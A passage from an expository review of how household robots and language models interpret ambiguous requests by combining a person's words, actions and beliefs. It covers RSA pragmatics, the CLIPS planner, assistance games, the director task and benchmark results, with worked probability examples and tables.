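Typing one more adjective is easy for someone sitting at a keyboard and trying to get the answer right, but a woman with an armful of books may find a longer sentence more of an effort. The tangram players in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment also shortened their descriptions once they could. A robot would have to estimate how much effort extra words take for the person and the situation, ideally from earlier requests whose meaning later became clear.

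### Reading too much into careless wording

A robot that expects people to use no more words than they need may mistake a needless word for a hint. Engelhardt and colleagues point out that a listener who hears "the large apple" may assume that there is also a smaller one. Likewise, if the woman says "the grey coat" when there is only one coat, the robot might conclude that another exists and go to look for it in the hall. Degen and colleagues' graded meanings suggest that the robot would do better to use "grey" to help check that the grey thing on the sofa is a coat and not a blanket.

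The opposite mistake is to treat a missing word as a hint. Suppose the woman wants the coat and says "that from the sofa" because it is the first phrase that comes to mind. The robot infers that she would have said "the coat" if she meant it, so it becomes more confident that she wants the book and hands it to her, even though her wording was no evidence for either object.

Allowing for carelessness in the model reduces this risk. Suppose she chooses her words carefully only half the time, and otherwise says "from the sofa" with probability 0.5 whichever of the two objects she wants. The probability of that phrase is then 0.35 if she wants the coat and 0.45 if she wants the book, so the probability that she wants the sofa book is 0.56, compared with 0.66 under the fully careful model. If she were always careless, it would be 0.50, the same as under a literal reading. Most people are probably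 somewhere in between, so the robot should treat her wording as weak evidence that better evidence can easily outweigh.

### Can language models make these inferences?

A robot that runs on a language model might not need the formulas if the model has already learned this kind of reasoning from text. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests this with a party game in which one player sees a number on a scale and gives a clue to it. For 70 on a scale from "hot" (0) to "cold" (100), one person wrote "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76. Across 100 such problems, the best models of early 2025 guessed the number nearly as accurately as people did. Adding RSA brought no significant improvement. But the models' guesses varied less than people's, and a robot may need that variation to know when it is unsure.

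Results were more mixed when the models had to interpret images. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners in Simple Reference Resolution Tasks?*, Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested image-capable models on transcripts of games in which one person described a colour to another. Given three colour patches, the best model picked the right one 87.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for people. With three-by-three grids of colours, it was right only 66.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for people.

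Much of the trouble with the grids was visual, since the models confused a position inside a grid with the position of the grid itself. Some of the errors on single patches were closer to the sofa problem. In one game the speaker said "orange", which also fitted another patch, but a speaker who meant that other patch would have said "red". The human listener and the best model chose the right patch, but five other models chose the wrong one. Junker and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, and all of them are now far behind the best, so the scores are little guide to what a new robot could do. The people in the original games could also ask questions, while the models only read the transcript.

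Models have had more trouble as speakers than as listeners, although in *On the Same Wavelength?*, adding RSA improved the clues they wrote. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) finds that when the context calls for "the" rather than "a", most models are much better at noticing the wrong choice than at making the right one.

In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026), a small vision-language model used an average of 15.4 words to describe an object in a photograph, and human listeners found the right object 75.2% of the time. Wright and Suhr then trained the model with a simulated listener that predicts where a person would look after each word, and rewarded words that brought the predicted gaze to the target. The descriptions shrank to 4.0 words and success rose to 80.0%. Training that rewarded only the final answer raised success to as high as 86%,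 but the descriptions grew to as many as 24.4 words.

The way a model phrases things matters even for a robot that only listens, because pragmatic inference requires an estimate of what a person would have said. Some systems, including CLIPS, the planner from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, get that estimate from a language model. If the language model would use fifteen words to refer to a coat, the robot may treat any short request as unusual and misjudge why it was short. Training the speaker model on people's own instructions, as Fried and colleagues do, can avoid this problem if those people were speaking in similar circumstances. Instructions typed for an online study may be a poor guide to what someone says while carrying an armful of books.

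## How can words and actions be combined in one inference?

When the woman asks for "that from the sofa", neither her words nor her actions are enough to identify a single object. The three packed books make both remaining books likely and the coat unlikely. Her words rule out the book on the table but fit the coat. The robot can combine this evidence using Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each object based on her actions, then multiplies it by the probability that she would have used those words to ask for that object.

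After three books, "box the books" has a probability of 0.87 and "pack books and clothes" has 0.13. Suppose that someone boxing only books is equally likely to want either remaining book, and that someone packing both is equally likely to want any of the three objects. Before she speaks, the probability that she wants the sofa book is then:

0.87 × 1/2 + 0.13 × 1/3 ≈ 0.48

The table book gets the same, and the coat gets 0.13 × 1/3, or about 0.04. (The coat had 0.10 when the robot was predicting what she would pick up next. That calculation allowed for slips, which matter less when someone asks for a particular thing, and it assumed that someone packing both would choose the coat half the time.)

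The middle columns of the table show each object's weight. The last column divides the sofa book's weight by the total.

| Evidence | Sofa book | Coat | Table book | Probability of the sofa book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Literal words only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Words and word choice | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Actions and literal words | 0.48 × 1 | 0.04 × 1 | 0 | 0.92 |
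| Actions, words and word choice | 0.48 × 0.39 | 0.04 × 0.20 | 0 | 0.96 |

Her actions make the sofa book about eleven times as likely as the coat, and her choice of words only doubles that ratio.

When the robot considered only her words, removing the penalty for extra words was enough to make the coat the more likely object. Once the robot also considers her actions, the same change lowers the sofa book's probability only from 0.96 to 0.90, so it would hand over the book either way. Its prior for her goal matters more. If the robot gives "box the books" a prior probability of 0.2 based on her habits, the sofa book's probability is 0.88.

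Multiplying the two kinds of evidence is correct only if her words and earlier actions are independent given her intention. They aren't quite independent, because she may assume that the robot, having watched her pack, already expects her to want a book. If she wanted the coat, she would then almost certainly say "the coat", because "from the sofa" would send the robot to the wrong object. Giving the RSA model a literal listener that has also watched her pack raises the probability of the sofa book above 0.99. But that figure assumes she knows the robot was watching and words her request carefully. If she is careful only half the time, the probability drops back to 0.96.

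### Every signal as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the general rule behind this multiplication. It treats whatever a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, under the assumption that she usually picks one that suits what she wants. To use a signal, a designer has to specify which options she had and what each one would mean for the robot's behaviour.

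When a person gives a robot an instruction, she chooses it over the other things she could have said. When she switches the robot off, her other option was to leave it running, so the robot can infer that she preferred it to stop rather than do whatever it was about to do. Even a neat row of shoes by the front door is evidence of what people want, because somebody took the trouble to line them up.

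The robot assigns each signal a Boltzmann probability with its own rationality parameter, then multiplies these probabilities. Jeon and colleagues show that the Boltzmann rule is equivalent to RSA when applied to language, and it gives a form of inverse planning when applied to movements. A robot can therefore combine a sentence with a push or a packed book without a special rule for each pair of signals.

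The choice of signal can itself be informative. Switching a robot off instead of correcting it suggests that a correction wouldn't have been enough. Similarly, the woman asks for something on the sofa instead of fetching it herself, so perhaps her hands are full.

As in RSA, the list of options is a weak point. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the list is wrong, or if people choose differently than the model assumes, the robot could infer a worse description of what people want than a designer could have written by hand.

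### Games in which only one player knows the goal

That rule covers what a robot should believe. To study what it should then do, researchers use a model called an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The assistant therefore benefits from learning what she wants, and she benefits from making that easy to learn. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016).

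Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to choose some actions for the information they will give the robot. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, the next block must go at the side for the first shape, but could go either at the side or on top for the second.

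Suppose the robot starts with probability *b* for the first shape and assumes that the person builds as if she were alone. If she places a block at the side, the probability rises to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is below one third, it stays below one half, no matter how rational the robot takes her to be. The robot then finishes the wrong shape, and she has no move that would prevent it.

Now suppose the robot assumes that she also chooses her moves to inform it. If she wanted the second shape, she could have shown this more clearly by putting the block on top. A block at the side is therefore strong evidence for the first shape. This is the same argument as the one about the coat's short name, applied to an action instead of a word.

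Solving an assistance game exactly usually takes too much computation, because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a special class of games in which one round of this reasoning is enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people are as good at strategy as the exact solutions assume. Their system, CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), starts from a fixed model of how the person behaves and looks for a good response to it.

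### How CLIPS interprets a request

One of the two settings for CLIPS is a grid maze called Doors, Keys & Gems. The person wants one of four coloured gems, and locked doors often block the way. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys and open doors but can't pick up gems.

CLIPS models the person in four steps:

1. She has a goal, such as the yellow gem.
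2. She plans for both parties, working out what she and the robot should each do to reach the goal cheaply.
3. She carries out her part of the plan and expects the robot to do its part.
4. When she speaks, she looks ahead in the plan, picks out a few salient steps and puts them into words. In the maze, the salient steps are picking up a key, handing one over and unlocking a door, and she mentions at most three.

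The robot then works backwards. For each possible goal, it computes a joint plan and lists the short commands that could summarise it. A language model estimates how likely the person's actual sentence is as a wording of each command. For example, "Can you pass me the red key?" is a likely wording of "the robot hands the human a red key" and a very unlikely wording of "the robot unlocks the blue door". Averaging over the commands for a goal gives the probability of the sentence under that goal. The robot combines it with the probability of her actions:

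P(goal | words, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | joint plan for the goal) × P(her actions | joint plan for the goal)

The language model only scores sentences and does not choose the robot's actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose older models without instruction tuning (OpenAI's curie and davinci-002) because tuning tends to make a model's probabilities overconfident. OpenAI withdrew curie in January 2024, so nobody can reproduce the maze results exactly.

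CLIPS starts with 33 possible values of the rationality parameter β, between 1/8 and 32, and updates their probabilities as it observes the person. If she wanders about, its estimate of her efficiency gradually falls. In the maze, it also allows for four possible sets of action costs, because she may prefer to leave more of the work to the robot.

The speaker in CLIPS is simpler than the one in RSA. She mentions a random selection of the salient steps and doesn't work out how a listener would interpret each possible phrase. But CLIPS connects her words to a plan, which basic RSA doesn't, so the robot can infer steps she never mentioned.

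### Why the robot must not learn from its own inaction

Because the joint plan includes the robot's own moves, the robot can easily mistake them for evidence of what the woman wants. Suppose it stands still while she packs three books. If she wanted help, a helper following her plan would usually be doing something. With made-up numbers, say the probability of standing still at each step is 0.2 if she wants help and 0.9 if she doesn't. A robot that counts its own stillness as evidence will lower the probability that she wants help from 0.5 to about 0.01 after three steps. It then has even less reason to move, and the longer it does nothing, the more confident it becomes that she doesn't want help.

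The robot actually stood still because it didn't know what she wanted. Her plan had no influence on that, so the robot's stillness can't be evidence about her plan. CLIPS handles this with the do-operator, computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an action imposed from outside the model. Writing the robot's action as do(*a*) means that the action isn't used to infer its supposed causes. In practice, the robot multiplies in the probability of the person's actions but not the probability of its own.

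*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. A model learns from an expert who always knows where the prize is, so in the training data the chosen box always contains it. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. If it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked, even though the right probability is still one half.

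The robot can still learn from the effects of what it does. If the model opens a box and finds a frog, the prize must be in the other box. If the robot brings the woman a book and she puts it back on the sofa, that is also evidence, because it was her action.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of CLIPS, models an outside onlooker who watches a person and a robot work as a team. The onlooker assumes that both are following the same plan, so the robot's moves do count as evidence. If a designer copied that formula into the robot itself, the robot would mistakenly treat its own moves as evidence.

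### From a belief to an action

After updating its probabilities, CLIPS estimates the cost of finishing the job under each goal for each possible action. It then averages each action's costs, weighted by the goals' probabilities, and takes the action with the lowest average. Three of the maze problems illustrate this.

In the first example, the person asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys. Her movements and the layout suggest that she is heading for the yellow gem, and only one of the red keys fits an efficient plan for getting there, so the robot picks up that one. A robot that used only the literal words could not tell which key she meant.

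In the second case, the person asks for one red key, but the red gem is behind two red doors. CLIPS infers that she wants the red gem and picks up both keys, because it models people as mentioning only some of the steps in their plans. A robot that takes the request literally brings one key, which leaves her stuck at the second door.

In the third problem, the person's goal remains uncertain. The person asks the robot to unlock a red door, and there are two. One is on the quickest route to the blue gem, which CLIPS infers is the more likely goal, but using the key there would put the green gem out of reach. CLIPS unlocks the other door, which leads to both gems.

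An example with made-up costs shows why. Suppose there is a 2/3 probability that she wants the blue gem. Opening the first door costs 10 if she wants the blue gem and 60 if she wants the green one, so the expected cost is about 27. Opening the second door costs 14 either way, so the robot can choose it without finding out which gem she wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this rule with one that picks a goal at random, weighted by probability, and follows the plan for it. The random rule opened the riskier door 66% of the time, but it did better in the single maze problem where CLIPS misjudged the goal. CLIPS misjudged it because the person's actions weren't efficient for the gem she wanted, and it confidently did the wrong thing, while the random rule sometimes helped.

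A known limitation of minimising expected cost in this way is that it relies on the robot's uncertainty disappearing after its next action. CLIPS therefore assigns no value to actions that would only gather information, such as waiting and watching or asking a question.

### The tests

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the maze and 25 for VirtualHome, a household simulator. The household goals included setting a table for one to four people, gathering the ingredients for a salad or stew, and putting out drinks and glasses. In each problem, the person took some actions and gave an instruction, and the robot then had to help. In ten of the household problems, the person gave more than one instruction.

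A hundred people also judged the maze problems. Each saw 15, chose the gems the person probably wanted, and said which keys or doors the robot should deal with.

The table compares CLIPS with a literal robot, with OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-4V, and with versions of CLIPS that use only one kind of evidence. The "true goal" columns give the average probability each method assigned to the person's actual goal. Plan lengths are relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means 26% longer. The last column gives the correlation with the raters' choices about how to help.

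| Method | True goal, maze | True goal, household | Plan length, maze | Plan length, household | Correlation with raters, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 | 0.45 |
| Literal words | – | – | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | – | – | – | 0.11 |

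In the maze, actions alone were barely better than guessing among the four gems, which would give the true one a probability of 0.25. CLIPS couldn't have averaged a probability of 1 for the true goal, because some problems fit more than one goal even with all the evidence. Human raters gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. CLIPS's goal probabilities matched the average rater's more closely than most individual raters' did, with a correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.85 for the median individual.

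Unlike the literal robot, the words-only version considers which goal would lead someone to say that sentence. It ignores only what she did beforehand. In the maze, it chose the right keys or doors with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.83, compared with 0.65 and 0.54 for the literal robot and 0.97 on both measures for CLIPS. Considering why someone is asking therefore helps a good deal, even when the robot has seen none of her earlier actions.

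These figures probably overstate how much a household robot would gain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deliberately made the instructions in many of the problems ambiguous or incomplete, and they allowed only one instruction in the maze because more would have made the goal too easy to guess. The literal robot also stopped after carrying out its command, so the simulated person had to finish the job alone, whereas a person in a real kitchen could ask again. The longer plans therefore result from that rule as well as from any misreading of the instruction.

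The robot in these tests also stopped updating its beliefs once it started to help. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it keep updating, the actions-only version's precision in the maze rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans went from 68% longer than those of the original CLIPS to 15% longer. In the household, its plans were 3% longer. When CLIPS itself kept updating, its household plans averaged 12% longer than the original's, because in one problem the robot and the simulated person got stuck reacting to each other.

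The 2023 experiment by Ying and colleagues shows the same pattern in people. Sixty people watched a team in the maze and read the instruction given at the start, while another 60 watched without it. At the start, those who had read the instruction gave the true gem an average probability of 0.51, compared with 0.23 for the others. By the end, the two groups were at 0.94 and 0.92. An instruction is most useful early, before the person's actions have revealed the same information. That early help matters to the woman by the sofa because she wants the book now.

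Words can also come before actions. Ghose and colleagues, who studied inference from actions alone, suggest that a person might state a broad goal and let the robot infer from her later actions how she plans to achieve it. The formula stays the same, because the robot multiplies its probabilities by the likelihood of each new piece of evidence whenever it arrives.

### An old baseline

We can infer very little about current models from the GPT-4V result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a preview version from November 2023 and tested it only in the maze. They gave it no worked examples and showed it only the last frame of each animation, whereas the human raters saw the whole animation.

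Many of its errors were visual. It referred to keys that weren't in the picture and failed to see which gems were behind which doors. Its written reasoning connected keys to doors and doors to gems sensibly, so its low score was mostly due to misreading the maze.

By mid-2025 the gap had closed on a similar test. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, collected judgments from 20 people on 30 new mazes with a person and an assistant. OpenAI's o3 correlated with the human judgments at 0.81, and GPT-4o at 0.36. The researchers' own system, LIRAS, which uses inverse planning, reached 0.78, but its difference from o3 is too small to mean much. The mazes and raters were different from those in the CLIPS tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable. o3 is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

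o3 was less reliable when the rules changed. In single-player mazes where a key could open any number of doors, its correlation fell to 0.52, while LIRAS stayed at 0.75. An explicit planner recomputes the sensible routes whenever the rules change, which may explain why LIRAS coped better.

### What CLIPS takes for granted

CLIPS considers every goal on a fixed list, which had only four to twelve entries in these tests, and every command that might summarise each plan. Both searches become impractical as the number of objects grows. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the observer proposes candidate goals and filters them with Bayes' rule instead of considering a complete list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) applies open-ended inference to both words and actions.

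Laidlaw and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, though without language. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. It uses a neural network to predict which kind of block belongs in each position and plans from those predictions, so it doesn't need to list the possible houses. In a test with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of building actions they needed. Players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. When it built walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a future version could treat chat messages as actions in the game, which would bring words into the same calculation.

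CLIPS also needs a person to build its planning model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues decided which actions count as salient, assigned the action costs and set up a separate planning method for each setting. The robot gets an exact description of the room and doesn't have to interpret camera images.

LIRAS automates part of this. A language model turns a description of the situation into a planning model written as code, a vision-language model reads the picture one grid square at a time, and an inverse planning program does the inference. When Ying and colleagues skipped inverse planning and had the language model answer directly from the same code, the correlation on the team mazes fell from 0.78 to 0.53. But LIRAS still works only on grids, and somebody has to specify the possible actions, so it is far from able to handle a real living room.

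The most serious limitation is probably that CLIPS never helped a real person. The human raters judged recorded scenes, and the plan lengths come from a simulated partner. That partner follows an efficient joint plan as long as the robot seems to be doing the same, which is very close to the behaviour CLIPS assumes.

Real people work less efficiently than models that only maximise reward. In the Minecraft study, such models finished about 96% of a house within five minutes, while real players had finished 42%. Laidlaw and colleagues got much closer to the players' pace by combining planning with imitation of recorded games. In the 2023 forerunner of CLIPS, Ying and colleagues noticed that the goal estimates could change just because the person stood idle for a few extra steps. A robot shouldn't conclude much from such a pause, since someone packing books might stop to read the back of one.

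### Pushing and talking to a blimp

In *HINT-Blimp*, Koley, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) combined words with physical cues on a real vehicle, a small helium blimp with rotors. A person wants it to fly to one of eight places in a room and can push it or say "go straight", "go left", "go right" or "go back". Both kinds of cue are imprecise, since a push towards one place may also fit its neighbour, and "go left" covers everything on that side.

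The robot keeps a large set of guesses, each consisting of a destination and a way of flying there. After a push, it gives more weight to guesses that predicted motion in roughly the direction of the push. After a spoken command, it gives more weight to guesses whose destination lies in the direction named. The robot then draws a new set of guesses in proportion to the weights and heads for the destination with the most support. This method, called a particle filter, approximates the multiplication that the robot by the sofa does exactly. The filter always keeps a few guesses for every destination so that one misleading push can't permanently eliminate the right destination.

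Five people completed 300 trials, a third with pushes only, a third with voice only and a third with both. A trial succeeded if the blimp reached the right place within five interactions. With both kinds of signal, 86% of trials succeeded, compared with 63% for voice alone. Most of the successes with both took two interactions. All five people said they had settled on using a push to set the rough direction and then a spoken command to choose among the remaining places.

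Combining pushes with speech also let people steer the robot around obstacles it had no information about. In one demonstration, an obstacle blocked the straight path to the destination. The person pushed the blimp towards a different place and then said "go right", and the blimp curved round the obstacle to its destination.

Koley and colleagues also tested how much a bad prior matters, this time in simulation. They put 40% of the initial guesses on the place farthest from the true destination. The robot needed an average of 1.88 interactions to settle on the right place, compared with 1.75 when it started with no preference. It recovered quickly because this filter gives each cue a lot of weight. The woman's packing is weaker evidence, so her habits had more effect on what the robot by the sofa inferred.

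The system can also use pointing gestures captured by a webcam, but the reported trials used only pushes and voice. The trials had four fixed commands, so they didn't test ambiguous sentences like the sofa request. The pushes were also deliberate signals to the robot, whereas the woman was only packing her books.

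## What if the person and the robot see or know different things?

The methods in the previous section mostly work from a single description of the room and assume that the person knows everything in it. That is a strong assumption in a home. The woman boxing books can't see everything the robot sees. She may also remember an object being somewhere it no longer is, or walk away after speaking. In each case, the robot can misread her if it assumes she knows what it knows about the room.

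### Two mugs, one of them hidden

Suppose a woman and a robot can both see a mug on the table, but only the robot can see a second mug behind a box. She says, "Could you pass me the mug?" Her words fit both mugs the robot can see, but the mug on the table is the only one that fits from her point of view.

She may still know about the hidden mug, because she could have put it there herself. Suppose that if she knows about both mugs, she is equally likely to want either, and she says just "the mug" 20% of the time, since she would usually say which one. If she knows only about the mug on the table, she always says "the mug". The table shows the results for these made-up numbers.

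| Chance that she knows about the hidden mug, before she speaks | The same chance after she says "the mug" | Probability that she wants the mug on the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

A person's words are evidence about what she knows as well as what she wants. Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023) explain in *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication* that speakers use a phrase like "the dog" when they can reasonably assume that the listener will know which dog they mean.

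Now suppose she left her own mug on the table and went into the next room. While she was away, the robot put it in the dishwasher and set the other mug on the table. She calls, "Could you bring me the mug on the table?" She means her own mug, which is in the dishwasher, but her words now describe the other one.

The robot needs to track both what she believes about the room and what is actually there. It should use her beliefs to work out that she means her own mug, then use the room's actual state to plan a route to the dishwasher. Inverse planning should also account for her beliefs. If she walks to the table to get her mug, the trip makes sense because she believes the mug is there, even though it isn't.

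Her goal determines whether the other mug would do. A clean mug from the table is probably better than a dirty one from the dishwasher if she just wants a drink, but not if she is packing her own crockery.

### Do people keep track of what a speaker can see?

Psychologists study this with the director task. A listener and a "director" sit on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots, some of which have backs that block the director's view. Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested 20 listeners with a director who secretly followed a script. In one arrangement, the listener could see three candles, but the smallest was hidden from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle", he must have meant the smaller of the other two.

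Listeners looked at the hidden slot for an average of 420 milliseconds when it held an object that fitted the request, and for 178 milliseconds when it held something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey. A fitting object also delayed their final choice by about 1.4 seconds. In 23% of those trials they reached for the hidden object, and usually picked it up and moved it. In a second experiment, 40 listeners put the objects in the hidden slots themselves, so they knew which ones the director couldn't see. They still reached for the wrong object in 20% of trials.

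Keysar and colleagues conclude that listeners sometimes start from their own view and correct it afterwards. They think this shortcut usually works, because speakers tailor their requests to the listener and can point out mistakes. The experiment's script prevented this tailoring by making every key instruction ambiguous. The candle hidden from the speaker also fit the words better than the intended one, because it was the smallest the listener could see.

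In later experiments that Heller and Brown-Schmidt review, the listener saw two glasses and the speaker saw only one. Listeners quickly picked the glass that the speaker could also see. The example with two mugs is more like the one with glasses than the one with candles, so a human helper would probably choose the right mug.

The candle errors still matter for researchers who score robots by how closely they agree with people, because a robot that copied human listeners perfectly in the director task would reach for the wrong object about one time in five.

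### Knowing what someone sees and using it

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on a version of the director task, without letting them reason step by step. A partition hid one coloured block from the director. The models correctly listed the blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time, but they chose the right block to move only 12.0% of the time and picked the hidden one 77.8% of the time. Seven models were wrong in all twelve scenes, while Gemini 3.0 Pro was right in all twelve. Asking the models to list the visible blocks first raised the share of correct moves to 59.3%.

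The same trick made models less accurate in a study two months later. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, which could reason before answering, on 160 new scenes. Without the extra question, five of six GPT models chose the hidden block in at most 7% of replies. Asking first what the director could see raised the rate by 12 to 88 percentage points across the six, even though the models mostly answered that question correctly. The written reasoning of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, suggests why. The model often noted the director's view but then disregarded it and chose the block that was largest from its own side.

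Guo and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt to explain that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks and was referring only to blocks the director could see. Even without that sentence, the strongest model they tested, GPT-6 Astra, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies.

These results suggest that current models can take another person's view into account, but that some do so unreliably when the prompt doesn't specify what the speaker knows. A designer could add that information to the prompt, but the robot would first have to work it out.

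### Keeping a second map

In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026), the robot keeps one map of where objects are and another, initially identical, of where the person thinks they are. Whenever the robot sees the person, it estimates which way she is facing and which objects are in her line of sight, then copies their positions from its own map into hers. If it loses sight of her for a while, it works out her likely route and adds what she would have seen on the way. In the mug example, her map would still show the mug on the table after the robot had moved it.

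They tested this in a simulated home. A person came back to find most objects in new places, then walked through the rooms with the robot behind her. The robot estimated where she thought each object was, with an average error of about 0.36 metres. That is accurate enough to distinguish the table from a dishwasher across the room, but perhaps not two neighbouring shelves. Perfect recognition of objects and people didn't reduce the error.

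The robot assumed that the person noticed everything in view, and the simulated person did. Real people walk past things without noticing them, so the robot would sometimes assume they know about things they missed. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but they measured its accuracy only in simulation.

A person with a false belief doesn't always need help. *MindPower* (2025) includes a video in which David leaves a mug on a table, Mia puts it in the dishwasher while he is away, and he comes back and looks around. The robot is supposed to infer that he is looking for the mug and bring it to him. But if he had come back for his keys, telling him about the mug would only have distracted him.

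*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of scene into a live test in which the robot watches events and should act only when a person is stuck. The paper's system, MindClaw, keeps one table of where objects are and another of where each person believes those objects are. It completed 14.36% of tasks, compared with 3.80% for GPT-5.4, the best of the ordinary models. Most of those models almost never acted, so they failed nearly every time a person needed help and were nearly always right otherwise.

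Without the belief table, MindClaw completed no tasks. This shows how heavily MindClaw relies on the table, but another system might manage without one. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is also uneven, because MindClaw had rules drawn from practice runs on similar tasks. Even with that advantage, MindClaw failed about six times out of seven.

### When the person knows more

In the mug examples, the robot knows something that the person doesn't. *Situated Instruction Following*, the 2024 benchmark by Min and colleagues, tests the reverse. In a simulated house, the robot first explores and makes a map. Some objects then move without its knowledge, and a person gives it an instruction along with hints about what has changed. There are three types of task:

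- **Static:** the robot puts an object somewhere, and neither the object nor the destination has moved.
- **Moved object:** the person has moved the object the robot needs. She may name the room or only mention what she is doing there, such as washing her face.
- **Moving person:** the person asks the robot to bring her something, says what she will be doing, and starts walking.

The robot can use its old map, the spoken hint, what it knows about which activities belong in which rooms, and the direction the person is walking. For example, "I will be washing vegetables" suggests a kitchen.

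Min and colleagues tested two systems. Reasoner used GPT-4o to choose a new action each time it finished the last one. On moving-person tasks, every 20 time steps it also received a list of the rooms ahead of the person and decided whether it had enough evidence to stop following her. Prompter used GPT-3.5 to write a plan at the start and then stuck to it. The table shows success rates on the 40 test tasks of each type in houses not used for training. The "correct plan" rows show the success rates when the researchers supplied the right plan.

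| Planner | Recognition and grasping | Static | Moved object | Moving person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | perfect | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoner | perfect | 90% | 68% | 58% |
| Prompter | perfect | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Correct plan | realistic | 38% | 53% | 63% |
| Reasoner | realistic | 28% | 23% | 18% |
| Prompter | realistic | 20% | 8% | 20% |

The benchmark's main score also penalises detours. On that measure, Reasoner with perfect recognition and grasping got 81, 52 and 38 out of 100 on the three types of task.

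Both planners had more trouble when things had moved, but poor recognition and grasping hurt their performance at least as much. On the validation tasks with perfect recognition where the person moved, Reasoner succeeded in 75% of those where her destination was ambiguous, but in only 15% of those where it was clear. It often kept following her after it had enough information to fetch the object. A clear task counts as a failure if the robot follows her for more than 50 steps, so she may still have received what she asked for in some of the failed tasks.

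GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 are much weaker than the models of late 2026, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The benchmark is still a useful test of whether a robot can tell when to keep watching and when to act.

### When the robot mishears

A robot may also miss part of what the person said. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the person's goal to interpret speech the robot misheard. A speech recogniser first turns the request into text, and a language model estimates how well each possible task fits it. If one task is clearly the best match, the robot does it. Otherwise, the robot uses inverse planning to infer the person's goal from her actions, works out which tasks would help, and combines that information with the text, much as CLIPS does.

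In one demonstration, a person puts a bowl and milk on a table and asks for the cereal box, but the robot's speech recogniser outputs "CD box". The bowl and milk suggest that the person wants cereal or possibly coffee, and "cereal" sounds more like "CD" than "coffee" does, so the robot fetches the cereal.

For a larger test, five people recorded 280 instructions for simulated household tasks. The researchers expanded these into 3,080 recordings by adding background noise, synthetic accents and mispronounced words. They also filmed a person preparing breakfast in 36 videos. The table shows how often each method identified the right task.

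| Method | Simulated household | Breakfast videos |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 44% | 64% |
| Speech only (Whisper recogniser) | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini Pro, speech and actions | 70% | 64% |
| SIFToM | 74% | 83% |
| People | 80% | 100% |

In the simulated household, about 70% of SIFToM's wrong guesses were still useful for the person's goal, compared with less than 40% for the other automatic methods. Getting more words right didn't reliably help. Gemini Pro made fewer transcription errors than Whisper when both had only the audio, but identified the right task equally often. The speech models are from 2024 or earlier, so a current robot would probably mishear less.

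SIFToM chooses from a fixed list of goals and assumes that the person and the robot see the same room. If the person asks for the mug on the table when the table is empty, a robot making this assumption could decide that it misheard, when in fact the person wrongly thinks the mug is there.

### Deciding what to say

If the robot knows that her mug is in the dishwasher, it could simply tell her. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, offer a rule for when to do so. The robot estimates what the person believes and plans to do, then works out how her plan would change if she learned a particular fact:

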